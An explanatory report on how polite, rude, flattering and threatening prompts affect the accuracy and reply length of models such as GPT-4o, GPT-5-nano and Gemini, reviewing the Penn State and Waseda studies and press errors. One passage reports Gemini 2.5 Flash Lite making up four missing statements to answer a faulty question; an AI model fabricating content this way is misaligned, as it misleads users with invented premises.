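# Prompt tone in large language models: effects on accuracy and on the people who use them

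## What superficial prompt cues are and why their cost to users is in question

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to generate text in reply to other text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models. A prompt is the text that a person or another program gives the model, and most of it usually states a task. People also express politeness, impatience and sometimes contempt in their prompts. A model's answer can change with this tone, even when the task stays the same.

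*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025), a Pennsylvania State University study, included this problem in a test of OpenAI's GPT-4o: Jake gives half his money to his brother, spends $5 and has $10 left. How much did he have at the start? The model chooses among $10, $20, $30 and $40, and the correct answer is $30. A neutral prompt contains only the question. A very polite one opens with "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and an insulting one with "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" All three prompts have the same amounts, options and correct answer, but they differ in attitude and in how much someone has to type or read before the question.

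Courtesies and insults are superficial prompt cues, which are features of a prompt's wording that add nothing to the task. Tone is the attitude a prompt expresses. In this report, it mostly means where the prompt falls on a scale from flattering and polite to rude and threatening. The tone effect is the difference in outcome between two tones tested on the same tasks. When the outcome is accuracy, researchers give the effect in percentage points.

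Tone is one of many surface features of a prompt that can affect a model's answers. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which minor changes of format and wording moved accuracy by up to 76 points on certain benchmarks. Unlike a stray line break, an insult can bother the people who have to write or read it. If insults did improve answers, that gain would have to be weighed against their effect on user well-being, meaning the mood, comfort, dignity and social habits of the people who write or read the prompts.

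### Kinds of cue

The polite and insulting examples in the table come from the 2025 test. The flattery and the threat come from *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026), a follow-up with seven tones. The other examples are illustrations.

| Cue | What it adds to the task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | Courtesy, or a softer form of request | "Could you please solve this problem" |
| Flattery | Praise of the model | "Your wisdom and logic are beyond question." |
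| Insult | Contempt for the model | "Hey gofer, figure this out." |
| Threat | Harm to the model if it fails | "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." |
| Reward | A benefit to the model if it succeeds | A promise of a tip for a correct answer |
| Emotional appeal | High stakes or feelings on the user's side | "This is very important to my career." |
| Emphatic wording | Stress on an instruction, without hostility | "You MUST choose one option." |

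A hostile prompt insults, demeans or threatens the model. Emphatic wording does not count as hostile, since a developer can write MUST in capitals without contempt.

Actual prompts often mix these ingredients. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses eight English versions of one instruction, graded by politeness. The most polite begins "Could you please answer the question below?" The rudest combines an insult, "scum bag", with a veiled threat, "you know what will happen if I see any reasons". The version two steps above it includes the words "You must follow the order", which are stern but not insulting. The "poor creature" in Dobariya and Kumar's Penn State test is fairly mild beside "scum bag", a difference they noted when comparing their results with the earlier ones. Two studies can therefore disagree about the effects of rudeness partly because they tested different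 forms of it.

There is also no good way to measure tone. In their paper on inference cost, Kumar and Dobariya assigned the tone labels themselves and then checked them with VADER, a program that scores the sentiment of a text from its vocabulary, from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). Their flattering prefix scored 0.95 and their threat −0.77. The prefix that opens "Are you completely stupid?" scored only −0.10, close to both a curt command without insults (−0.09) and the neutral prefix (0). Most human readers would rate the insult as much more negative. Kumar and Dobariya call the scores a lightweight check, and the scores support the labels at the two ends of the scale better than the order in the middle.

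### Where tone ends and instruction begins

Much prompt wording adds information to the task, such as a clearer goal or a required format, so it is no surprise when it changes the answers. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton School tested one such case in *Prompting Science Report 1*. They asked GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini 198 doctoral-level science questions, 100 times each, with and without a closing line that told the model how to phrase its answer. Without that line, the share of questions that a model got right on all 100 attempts fell by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini. The same team also compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question", which is much closer to a change of tone alone.

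Tone and instruction can be hard to separate. One of the prefixes that Dobariya and Kumar classed as rude reads "Try to focus and try to answer this question". It is condescending because it implies that the model's attention has wandered, but it is also an instruction to concentrate, which a teacher might give kindly. In their later work on inference cost, the polite prefix includes a request to evaluate the question "carefully", which is nearly the same request in more polite words. If either prefix raised accuracy, the tone and the instruction would be equally plausible causes.

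That later set of prefixes has a second case, which matters more because the outcome of interest there was reply length. The rude prefix forbids "any extra text" and the insulting one demands an answer "without any useless commentary", while the polite and flattering prefixes don't ask for brevity. The rudeness could explain a shorter reply to the rude prompt, but a polite request for brevity might have had the same effect, and the comparison cannot separate the two. A fair test would also include a version that removes the hostile tone but keeps any usable instruction.

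### How a prompt becomes a score

Before a model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The flattering prefix in the inference-cost study has 25 words and, by the authors' estimate, 26 tokens. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. The tokens of an insult enter the same calculation as the dollar amounts in Jake's sum, and nothing marks them as irrelevant. Each token the model generates, called an output token, requires a full pass through the model, and providers usually bill by the number of output tokens.

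A model that has only learned to predict text may continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore add instruction training, which trains the model further on examples of requests with good replies. They often use human feedback too. People compare replies, and the training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. Afterwards the model treats "respond with only the letter" as an instruction to follow. Kumar and Dobariya suggest that training on human feedback is the likely source of sensitivity to tone, though they write that the mechanism is not well understood.

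Most experiments on tone use multiple-choice tests because a program can mark them. In the 2025 Penn State test, a script sent GPT-4o each question with four options and an instruction to disregard the session so far and reply with only a letter. The script then compared the letter with the answer key, and accuracy was the share of questions answered correctly. Guessing yields 25% on average, and a correct guess counts as much as a reasoned answer. One question is worth two percentage points on a 50-question test, but less than a fifth of a point on the 570 questions of the 2026 follow-up. The inference-cost study instead asked for step-by-step reasoning with the chosen letter on a final line, which gives tone more text to affect before the model gives its answer.

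A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. It usually chooses each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which should remove the variation but in practice only reduces it. Meincke and colleagues used temperature 0 and still found many questions that a model answered correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. They therefore had to decide how many of the 100 attempts at a question must be right for it to count as correct. With the format line in place, GPT-4o beat random guessing by about 22 points when a majority of attempts had to be right. When all 100 had to be right, the difference was 5 points and not statistically significant.

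A run is one pass of a model through the whole question set. Repeated runs show how much the model's own randomness moves the score, but not how the score would change with other questions, so an effect that appears consistent across runs can still depend on a handful of questions. In an extreme case from the 2026 follow-up, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave effectively identical answers in all ten runs, so the ten runs provided no more information than one. For that model, Dobariya and Kumar used item-level tests, which compare two tones question by question and so account for the choice of questions.

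### Who writes harsh text, and who sees it

In the experiments, an insult is a string at the front of a prompt. In actual use, someone or something has to add that string, which can happen in four places.

The user can write the insult, in which case they also see it on the screen, as does anyone who later reads the conversation. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reports a survey by Tidio, a company that sells chatbots, in which nearly 70% of users admitted to swearing at one. In an earlier survey by the publisher Future, 67% of Americans and 71% of Britons described themselves as polite to AI. Both are company surveys based on self-reports, but their figures are compatible, since many people are polite to chatbots and also swear at them, often in the same conversation.

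An interface can encourage harsh prompts through a tip, a template or a suggested rewording. The designer chooses the words, and the user reads them and is likely to send them. Even people who would never have sworn at a chatbot unprompted are then shown insults that the product recommends.

A developer can write such a cue into the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation. The developer and any colleagues who maintain the prompt see the cue. Users normally see only the replies, though a harsh instruction may affect those too.

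Finally, software can rewrite prompts on their way to the model. A program tuned for accuracy could turn a user's polite request into a threat, and possibly no person would read the result unless an engineer opened the logs. If harsh wording did raise scores, the program could start using it without anyone deciding to be rude.

A result from one of these places may not hold in another. In the inference-cost study, the tone prefix was in the user's message, and the system prompt was courteous and identical for every tone. An insult in the system prompt might have a different effect.

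### How the question became public

People joked about being polite to chatbots before researchers studied the subject. According to Scientific American, the running joke that users should be nice to chatbots or suffer when the machines rise up dates back to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, played on the same joke on 16 April 2025. According to Quartz, a user on X had asked how much the company had lost in electricity costs from people being polite to its models. Altman replied, "tens of millions of dollars well spent--you never know" (Malay Mail, 2025). Quartz judged from the tone that the figure was probably not precise, and it is a poor basis for any calculation. Politeness does use some electricity, though. A "please" inside a request adds about one token to the input, but a separate "thank you" triggers a whole new reply. The provider pays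 for that electricity, and the cost has nothing to do with how anybody feels.

On a panel in Miami the same year, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said, "All models tend to do better if you threaten them," according to Laptop Mag's *We don't circulate this much*. Windows Central's *I'm going to kidnap you* reports that the remark came from an episode of the podcast *All-In*, and that Brin specified physical violence and gave a threat of kidnapping as his example. The remark was an aside in a conversation that, according to MediaPost's *Google's Brin Claims AI Works Better When Threatened*, had been about a model's attempt to work out deaths per decade in Formula One racing. Brin gave no measurements to support the claim, and he introduced the kidnapping example with the word "historically", so it is unclear whether he meant current models. Laptop Mag also reported ethicists' concern that people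 who bully a chatbot may become unpleasant elsewhere, a transfer of habits known as carry-over.

The first Penn State paper, published in October 2025, reported 84.8% accuracy for very rude prompts and 80.8% for very polite ones. Quiroz-Gutierrez returned to this result in *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, published in Fortune in November 2026. By then, most users could no longer get GPT-4o. The article also covered newer findings on computing cost and a new rule from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, against sustained cruelty towards its models.

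Dobariya and Kumar wrote that they did not advocate "hostile or toxic interfaces", and that a model's sensitivity to superficial cues could create "unintended trade-offs between performance and user well-being". They warned that insulting language could harm user experience, accessibility and inclusivity and contribute to harmful norms of communication. These concerns are reasonable, but the experiment did not test them. A script sent all 250 prompts and collected the model's answer letters, and the study did not measure anyone's mood, comfort or later behaviour.

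## The Penn State experiments on rude and polite prompts

Dobariya and Kumar have published three papers on tone. The first, from October 2025, reported that GPT-4o became more accurate as prompts became ruder. The second, from May 2026, repeated that test and added a larger test of four models. The third, from July 2026, deals with the length of the replies and therefore their cost. The size of tone's effect on accuracy differs between papers, and in several cases so does its direction.

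### Fifty questions in five tones

For the first test, Dobariya and Kumar used Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that browses the web and compiles reports, to generate 50 questions of moderate to high difficulty in mathematics, science and history. One was how likely two parents who each carry one copy of a recessive gene are to have a child who shows the trait (25%). They put each question into five tones, mostly by adding a prefix, and sent the resulting 250 prompts to GPT-4o in ten runs.

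| Tone | Prefixes | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very polite | "Can you kindly consider the following problem and provide your answer." or "Can I request your assistance with this question." or "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" | 80.8% | 80%, 82% |
| Polite | "Please answer the following question:" or "Could you please solve this problem:" | 81.4% | 80%, 82% |
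| Neutral | None | 82.2% | 82%, 84% |
| Rude | "If you're not completely clueless, answer this:" or "I doubt you can even solve this." or "Try to focus and try to answer this question:" | 82.8% | 82%, 84% |
| Very rude | "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" or "Hey gofer, figure this out." or "I know you are not smart, but try this." | 84.8% | 82%, 86% |

Accuracy rose at every step from very polite to very rude, and half of the rise came in the last step. Dobariya and Kumar called the experiments preliminary and suggested that more advanced models might ignore tone and focus on the question.

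The prompts differed less in tone than their labels suggest, because all of them included the sentence "Please answer this multiple choice question" as part of the standard instruction to reply with a single letter. In one rude prompt, GPT-4o received this "please" a few words before "Hey gofer". The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding insults or more courtesy to a request that was already polite, and no prompt was strictly neutral, with only the task in it.

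Deep Research also supplied the answer key. Where the key is wrong, the script marks a correct answer as an error, and a tone that leads the model away from the correct answer appears to improve accuracy. The key probably contains few mistakes. When Dobariya and Kumar later gave the same questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, both models' answers matched the key on at least 97% of the questions in every tone.

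### What a difference of two questions can show

GPT-4o answered an average of 40.4 out of 50 questions correctly when the prompt was very polite and 42.4 when it was very rude, a difference of two questions, or four percentage points.

Dobariya and Kumar compared the tones with paired t-tests. A t-test divides the average difference between two conditions by an estimate of how much that average varies by chance:

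t = average difference ÷ (standard deviation of the differences ÷ √number of pairs)

Each t-test compared two tones by pairing their runs, which gave ten differences. Runs in the same tone hardly varied. For instance, all ten very polite runs scored between 80% and 82%, so each had either 40 or 41 correct answers. Little variation makes the divisor in the t formula small, and therefore t large. If the ten differences between very polite and very rude had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, t would be 4 ÷ (1.5 ÷ √10), or about 8.4, well above the 2.26 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. Eight of the ten pairs of tones differed significantly. The exceptions were very polite against polite, and neutral against rude.

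This calculation treats the runs as the sample, so its result applies only to these 50 questions. A hundred runs with the same spread would make t about three times as large but would provide no more evidence about other questions.

An item-level test treats the questions as the sample. When answers are either right or wrong, the standard choice is McNemar's test. It takes one answer per question in each tone and sets aside questions where the two answers were both right or both wrong. The remaining questions are either gains (wrong when polite, right when rude) or losses (right when polite, wrong when rude). If tone made no difference, a changed question would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. In the exact version of the test, the p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction.

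If rude prompts gained two questions and lost none, p = 0.5, because two fair coins land on the same side half the time. If they gained three and lost one, the net gain is still two, but p rises to 0.625, because ten of the 16 equally likely results of four tosses are at least as uneven as three to one. Dobariya and Kumar did not report how many answers changed in each direction, but no split with a net gain of two gives a p below 0.5. The smallest change that would bring p below 0.05 is six questions, all in the same direction, which is 12 points on a 50-question test.

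The number of questions needed to detect a four-point effect depends on how often answers change. Let g be the share of questions gained and l the share lost. For an 80% chance of finding the effect at the 5% level (a power of 80%), the usual approximation is:

n ≈ [1.96 × √(g + l) + 0.84 × √(g + l − (g − l)²)]² ÷ (g − l)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. If 6% of questions are gained and 2% lost, g + l is 0.08 and g − l is 0.04, so the formula gives 0.624 ÷ 0.0016, or about 390 questions. If 10% are gained and 6% lost, the effect is still four points, but the extra changes add noise, so the required number of questions rises to about 780.

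### The same questions a second time

In February 2026, Dobariya and Kumar tested GPT-4o on the 50 questions again, using the same five tones and ten runs for each. Accuracy was 82.2% for very polite prompts, 81.8% for polite, 80.4% for neutral, 80.6% for rude and 82.6% for very rude. Accuracy no longer rose steadily with rudeness, and neutral prompts now did worst. Very rude prompts still scored highest, but their lead over very polite ones had shrunk from two questions to a fifth of a question.

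The t-tests on runs again produced some significant results, one of which contradicted the first paper. Very polite prompts scored 1.4 points below neutral ones in 2025 (p = 0.0024) but 1.8 points above them in 2026 (p = 0.023). The questions were the same, so they cannot explain the reversal. OpenAI may have changed the model it offered under the name GPT-4o, or runs made close together may resemble each other more than runs made months apart. In either case, ten runs from a single period would not reliably predict results in the next. Dobariya and Kumar attributed most of GPT-4o's variation between tones to noise.

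Dobariya and Kumar also gave the 50 questions to three other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a cheaper version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had the widest range, from 84% for neutral prompts to 92% for very rude ones. That is a difference of four questions, and McNemar's test would give p = 0.125 even if very rude prompts gained four correct answers and lost none. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 97.2% and 99.2%, and GPT-5-nano between 99.2% and 99.6%. Dobariya and Kumar inferred that more advanced models seem to be "impervious to tones". But these two models answered almost every question correctly, which left little room for tone to make a difference, and GPT-5-nano was highly sensitive to tone on harder questions in the same paper.

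### Seven tones and 570 questions

The harder questions came from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of 15,900 multiple-choice questions from elementary to professional level. Dobariya and Kumar took ten questions from each of its 57 subjects. They added a flattering and a threatening tone to the original five, and neutral prompts again had no prefix. Some of the threatening prefixes also included insults to the model, such as "the worst of all scumbags", so the results for that tone combine threats and abuse. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs, in per cent.

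| Tone | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 80.8 | 78.1 | 89.8 | 60.5 |
| Very polite | 81.0 | 80.3 | 90.0 | 72.6 |
| Polite | 81.0 | 81.1 | 89.9 | 73.0 |
| Neutral | 81.3 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 70.9 |
| Rude | 81.0 | 79.8 | 90.3 | 72.5 |
| Very rude | 81.2 | 78.0 | 90.0 | 67.0 |
| Threatening | 79.3 | 71.2 | 90.7 | 64.2 |

GPT-5-nano scored highest with neutral prompts, and threats lowered its score by about 11 points, or 63 questions. Threats also lowered the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 1.3 points. For GPT-4o, only the threatening tone differed significantly from neutral, so the model that produced the original headline result showed no benefit from rudeness on a test more than 11 times as long.

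Dobariya and Kumar used item-level tests only for the results from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose ten runs were effectively identical. They first applied Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two conditions, and found differences between the seven tones far larger than chance would explain. They then compared each tone with neutral in exact McNemar tests, using the Holm correction to set a stricter standard for multiple comparisons. Flattery lowered accuracy by 10.4 points, threats by 6.7 and very rude prompts by 3.9, all significant differences. The polite, very polite and rude prompts scored about two points above neutral, but these differences were not significant. The best-supported accuracy result in the May paper is therefore that heavy flattery, threats and strong insults made a small model perform worse.

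The tests for the other three models also used runs as the sample, but the published averages allow a rough check. GPT-5-nano's net loss of 63 questions is significant under McNemar's test however many answers changed in both directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain under threat is a much weaker result, since 1.3 points is only seven or eight questions out of 570. A net gain of eight would be significant if ten questions were gained and two lost (p = 0.039), but not if 11 were gained and three lost (p = 0.057). By the formula above, reliably detecting an effect of this size would take about 2,200 questions if 3% were gained and 1.7% lost. Every other prefix, including the polite ones, also raised this model's score above that of the bare question, so part of the gain under threat may come from the presence of a prefix, whatever its tone.

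Dobariya and Kumar also compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's results by subject and found a significant tone effect in 39 of the 57 subjects. In the most sensitive subjects, including professional law, formal logic and high-school physics, accuracy varied by 18 to 23 percentage points. Each subject had ten questions, so this is a difference of about two questions, and the researchers acknowledge that samples this small have little statistical power.

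### Tone and the length of the reply

In the May experiments, response times for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite differed by as much as 40% between tones, which was consistent with the authors' conjecture that tone affects how much a model reasons. In July, Kumar and Dobariya measured output tokens. They kept the 570 questions and wrote new prefixes of 18 to 25 words for all seven tones, including neutral. They asked for step-by-step reasoning before the final letter and switched off the Gemini models' hidden reasoning so that the count covered only visible text. Each cell of the table gives average accuracy, followed by average output tokens per reply.

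| Tone | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 88.63%; 291 | 86.30%; 1,373 | 89.21%; 928 | 86.84%; 1,943 |
| Very polite | 88.47%; 286 | 86.31%; 1,379 | 88.49%; 895 | 86.49%; 1,979 |
| Polite | 88.70%; 277 | 86.18%; 1,366 | 89.00%; 939 | 87.72%; 2,195 |
| Neutral | 87.84%; 270 | 86.37%; 1,216 | 90.12%; 800 | 88.25%; 1,222 |
| Rude | 89.04%; 223 | 86.79%; 1,199 | 87.65%; 725 | 85.26%; 1,652 |
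| Very rude | 88.16%; 261 | 86.98%; 1,278 | 87.74%; 798 | 85.96%; 1,822 |
| Threatening | 88.72%; 261 | 86.91%; 1,234 | 88.56%; 942 | 87.02%; 1,605 |

The two most striking effects of threats in the May results did not recur. GPT-5-nano now scored slightly higher with a threatening prompt than with a neutral one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.6 points lower. The cause of the change is uncertain because the new threat had different wording ("your environment will be wiped"), the neutral prompt had gained a prefix, and the models could reason before they answered. Reasoning probably accounts for much of the change. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score with neutral prompts rose from 70.9% to 88.25%, which is more than tone changed any model's overall score in the three papers. The gap between its scores with the best and worst tones shrank from 12.5 points to 3.

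Reply length varied much more than accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite varied the most, averaging 2,195 tokens after a polite prompt and 1,222 after a neutral one, a difference equal to 44.3% of the longer average. Compared with the neutral prompt, the polite prompt produced replies 80% longer and the rude prompt produced replies 35% longer. The difference between the longest and shortest replies was 23.2% for GPT-4o, 23% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 13.1% for GPT-5-nano.

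#### Accuracy against cost

A developer who pays by the token may accept slightly lower accuracy for a much shorter reply. Kumar and Dobariya therefore looked for the tones on the Pareto frontier, an economics term for the options that no other option dominates. One tone dominates another if it is at least as accurate and uses no more tokens, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. Among the remaining tones, a more accurate one always uses more tokens.

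For GPT-4o, the rude prompt had both the highest accuracy and the shortest replies, so it was the only tone on the frontier. The same was true of the neutral prompt for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. GPT-5-nano had three tones on its frontier: rude, threatening and very rude. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kumar and Dobariya list the neutral and rude prompts. Of these two, the one with shorter replies used 9% fewer tokens but was about 2.5 points less accurate. By their definition, the very rude prompt is also on the frontier, because its replies averaged three tokens fewer than the neutral ones.

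A case that turns on three tokens shows a weakness of the method, which takes every average at face value. GPT-5-nano's whole frontier covers 0.2 points of accuracy, or about one question out of 570. The paper also combines accuracy and cost in a utility score:

utility = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × token efficiency

Here w is the weight given to accuracy, and both measures are rescaled within each model so that the worst tone scores 0 and the best scores 1. With equal weights, the rude prompt ranks first for both OpenAI models and the neutral prompt ranks first for both Gemini models. But the rescaling exaggerates small differences. GPT-4o's accuracy varied by only 1.2 points across all seven tones, yet the neutral prompt scores 0 for accuracy and the rude prompt scores 1.

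#### Where the rude prompt failed

Kumar and Dobariya also read some of the replies. They found 25 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered correctly after the neutral prompt and incorrectly after the rude one. In about 20 of them, the model chose a plausible wrong option, often after a shortcut in its reasoning. One question asks at what angle to fire a cannon from a moving truck to send the ball as far as possible. After the rude prompt, the model applied the textbook rule of 45 degrees and ignored the truck's motion, in a reply of 435 tokens. After the neutral prompt, it calculated the range for the options and reached the correct answer of 49 degrees, in a reply of 10,358 tokens.

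Another of the 25 questions is faulty. It consists only of the words "Cultural homogenization", and its options refer to four missing statements. When the prompt was rude, the model pointed out that the statements were missing and concluded that the answer could not be determined, which counted as wrong. When the prompt was neutral, it made up four plausible statements, reasoned from them and picked the letter in the answer key. The reply marked wrong would have been more useful to a person who had sent the question by mistake.

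Kumar and Dobariya report no item-level test for this comparison, but their figures are enough to calculate one. The neutral prompt led to 503 correct answers and the rude prompt to 486, a difference of 17. If 25 questions favoured the neutral prompt, eight must have favoured the rude one. An exact McNemar test on 25 against eight gives p ≈ 0.005. For this model and these two prefixes, the neutral prompt's advantage is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of questions.

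#### Tone or a request to be brief

In the July paper, the two rude prefixes and the neutral one ask for a short reply, with the neutral one requesting "the single letter" of the correct option. The threatening prefix demands an instant answer. These four prefixes produced the four shortest average replies from GPT-4o, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rude and neutral prefixes again produced the shortest replies, but the threatening one produced the longest. A request for brevity or speed predicts reply length better than hostility does, since the neutral prefix produced short replies in every model, as the rude ones did.

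Bennett (2026), in *Does Being Rude to AI Work?*, tested polite, neutral and hostile prompts on six models and compared accuracy, token use and how the models responded. Rude prompts appeared to reduce token use, but much of that reduction disappeared once he separated tone from instructions to keep answers short. Arize, which sells tools for evaluating and monitoring AI systems, ran the test and published it on its company blog without peer review. The conclusion fits the pattern in the Penn State data. Some of the reduction remained, however, so tone may still have some effect of its own on length.

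If the saving comes from the instruction to be brief, a developer should get most of it with "Please answer briefly", and nobody has to write or read an insult. Brevity can make answers worse when a model needs room to reason, as with the cannon question, and a polite request to be brief could have the same effect.

### Errors in the press coverage

Quiroz-Gutierrez reported the four-point gap correctly in Fortune's first article on the 2025 paper. Futurism's *Something Wild Happens to ChatGPT's Responses When You're Cruel To It*, which credited Fortune with spotting the study, quoted the same two accuracies but added that the politest prompts had scored 75.8%. No tone in the Penn State test scored that low. The number matches the 75.82% that GPT-4 scored with the politest prompt in the 2024 study by Yin and colleagues, which Dobariya and Kumar cite in their discussion. It would make the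 gap between very polite and very rude prompts nine points instead of four. Futurism also placed the researchers at the University of Pennsylvania instead of Penn State. The Romanian outlet Antena 3 repeated both mistakes in *Ceva ciudat se întâmplă cu ChatGPT când îi vorbești urât*, which credited Futurism.

Other reports gave the right numbers but overstated what they meant. TechCabal's *Forget ‘please’* (2026) said that statistical testing "confirmed the pattern", which is true only of repeated runs on the same 50 questions. The article appeared in March, after Dobariya and Kumar had repeated their experiment but before they published the results. TechCabal and United Nations University's *The Politeness Paradox* both proposed that rude prompts work better because they are shorter and more direct. The prefixes in the experiment don't fit that explanation well. "You poor creature, do you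 even know how to solve this?" has 11 words, while "Please answer the following question" has five. The neutral prompts were the shortest but ranked third of the five tones in accuracy.

The 44.3% figure has also appeared without its context. It compares a polite prompt with a neutral one, but in November 2026 Quiroz-Gutierrez reported it in an article whose headline began with a reference to being mean to ChatGPT. Kumar told him that "rude, threatening language expressing urgency elicits shorter responses" than polite or flattering language. That holds on average for three of the four models in the July paper, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave longer replies to the threat than to any other prompt.

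## Politeness tests across models and languages

Yin and colleagues at Waseda University and the research institute RIKEN, both in Japan, tested politeness more than a year before the first Penn State paper. In *Should We Respect LLMs?*, they reasoned that because models learn from human writing, they might respond to courtesy much as people do. They predicted that impolite prompts would lead to more mistakes, stronger stereotypes and missing information, and that the best level of politeness would differ between languages.

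### Eight levels in English, Chinese and Japanese

Yin and colleagues wrote prompts at four levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, and native speakers helped them expand these to eight. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in all three languages, along with Meta's Llama 2 70B in English, ChatGLM3 in Chinese and Swallow 70B in Japanese. The English test had 5,700 questions from MMLU. The Chinese test had 5,200 from C-Eval, a similar benchmark, and the Japanese test had 5,591 from a version of MMLU that the team made with professional translators and Japanese teachers. The table gives the English scores, in per cent.

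| Level | How the prompt opens | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | "Could you please answer the question below?" | 60.02 | 75.82 | 55.11 |
| 7 | The same, with a slightly firmer second sentence | 58.32 | 78.74 | 55.26 |
| 6 | "Can you please answer" | 57.96 | 78.56 | 52.23 |
| 5 | "Please answer" | 58.07 | 78.21 | 50.82 |
| 4 | "Answer the question" | 57.86 | 79.09 | 51.74 |
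| 3 | "You are required to answer" | 59.44 | 73.86 | 49.02 |
| 2 | "You answer the question" | 57.14 | 76.56 | 51.28 |
| 1 | "Answer these question you scum bag!" | 51.93 | 76.47 | 28.44 |

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worst with the rudest prompt, which contains an insult and a veiled threat. As Dobariya and Kumar pointed out, scores at the other seven levels are much closer together, at 57% to 60% for GPT-3.5 and 49% to 55% for Llama 2. GPT-4 did slightly better with the rudest prompt than with the most polite one. Its lowest score came at level 3, which is stern but contains no insult. It answered about 300 fewer questions correctly at level 3 than at level 4, a gap too large to be explained by the choice of questions. Rudeness alone doesn't explain the gap either, since GPT-4 did better with both of the ruder prompts than at level 3.

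Llama 2's 28% is close to the 25% expected from guessing, and refusals may be part of the reason. In a separate test of bias, the model tended to refuse the rudest prompts and explain at length why. Yin and colleagues also tested the base version of Llama 2, which had no instruction training or human feedback, using prompts adapted to get usable answers. It scored 51% with the insult and 52% to 55% without it. They concluded that the later training largely determines how sensitive the model is to politeness.

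The levels also differ in whether the model may give reasons. At level 8 it doesn't "need to provide any reasons", while level 4 forbids them. A model that reasons before it answers may get more questions right. The marking could add to this advantage, because a reply counted as correct if the right option number appeared anywhere in it, and a reply that discusses several options is more likely to include that number. Looser instructions could therefore account for some of the benefit of politeness in these scores.

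For summarisation, the team used 500 news articles in each language and asked for two or three sentences. In English, the summaries matched human-written ones about equally well at every politeness level, but their length changed. GPT-4's averaged 68 words at level 8 and 58 at level 2. Compared with the most polite prompt, the rudest one made GPT-3.5's Japanese summaries 43% longer and GPT-4's Chinese summaries 28% shorter.

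The bias test used pairs of sentences differing only in a word such as "old" or "young". The model had to label each sentence positive, neutral or negative, and the bias index is the percentage of pairs that received two different responses. In Chinese, the rudest prompt produced the highest index for all three models and all four kinds of bias (age, gender, appearance and sexual orientation). For age, GPT-4's index was 31 at the rudest level and between 5 and 10 at the other politeness levels. This pattern did not appear in English, where GPT-3.5's gender index was lowest with the rudest prompt. With that prompt, the model often refused to label either sentence, which counts as equal treatment. The index also rises when a model labels sentences erratically, so the Chinese result could reflect less consistent answers as well as more prejudice.

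### Face, and what courtesy means in each language

Much of the research on politeness borrows from a theory that the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson published in 1978 and revised in 1987. Its central idea is face, the public self-image that people want others to respect. Positive face is the wish for approval, and negative face is the wish to be free from imposition. A request threatens negative face because it puts pressure on someone to act. Speakers can soften it with friendliness and common ground (positive politeness), soften it with apology, deference and indirectness (negative politeness), or leave it unsoftened ("bald on record"). Brown and Levinson expected speakers to soften a request more when they know the hearer less well, when the hearer has more power, and when their culture regards the request as a greater imposition.

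The theory describes people and applies to language models only indirectly. Models learn from text in which people managed each other's face, so they can associate a phrasing with the situations where people use it and the replies it usually gets.

An English speaker can write "Answer the question below" and reveal little about the relationship, but a Japanese speaker has to choose a verb form that expresses a relationship or a setting. Yin and colleagues explain that the Japanese honorific system, keigo, has forms that raise the other person's actions, forms that humble the speaker's own, and forms that mark a formal occasion. Using the wrong one can be rude even if the speaker meant to be polite. In their Japanese prompts, the verb "answer" ranges from *o-kotae itadakemasen ka*, a very deferential request, to *kotaero*, a rough command. Level 3 uses *kotaeyo*, which native speakers ranked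 among the ruder forms, although a written exam can use it without offence.

In Japanese, GPT-3.5 scored highest (52.0%) at level 2, the rough command, which had produced its second-lowest score in English. It scored lowest (44.8%) at level 1, where an insult and a threat follow the same command. Swallow did best at level 6, a polite request, and Yin and colleagues suggest that this form is more common in Japanese exams. In Chinese, GPT-3.5's second-lowest score came with the most polite prompt. They suggest that this is because Chinese exam questions don't include courtesies, so the model has had less exposure to the two together.

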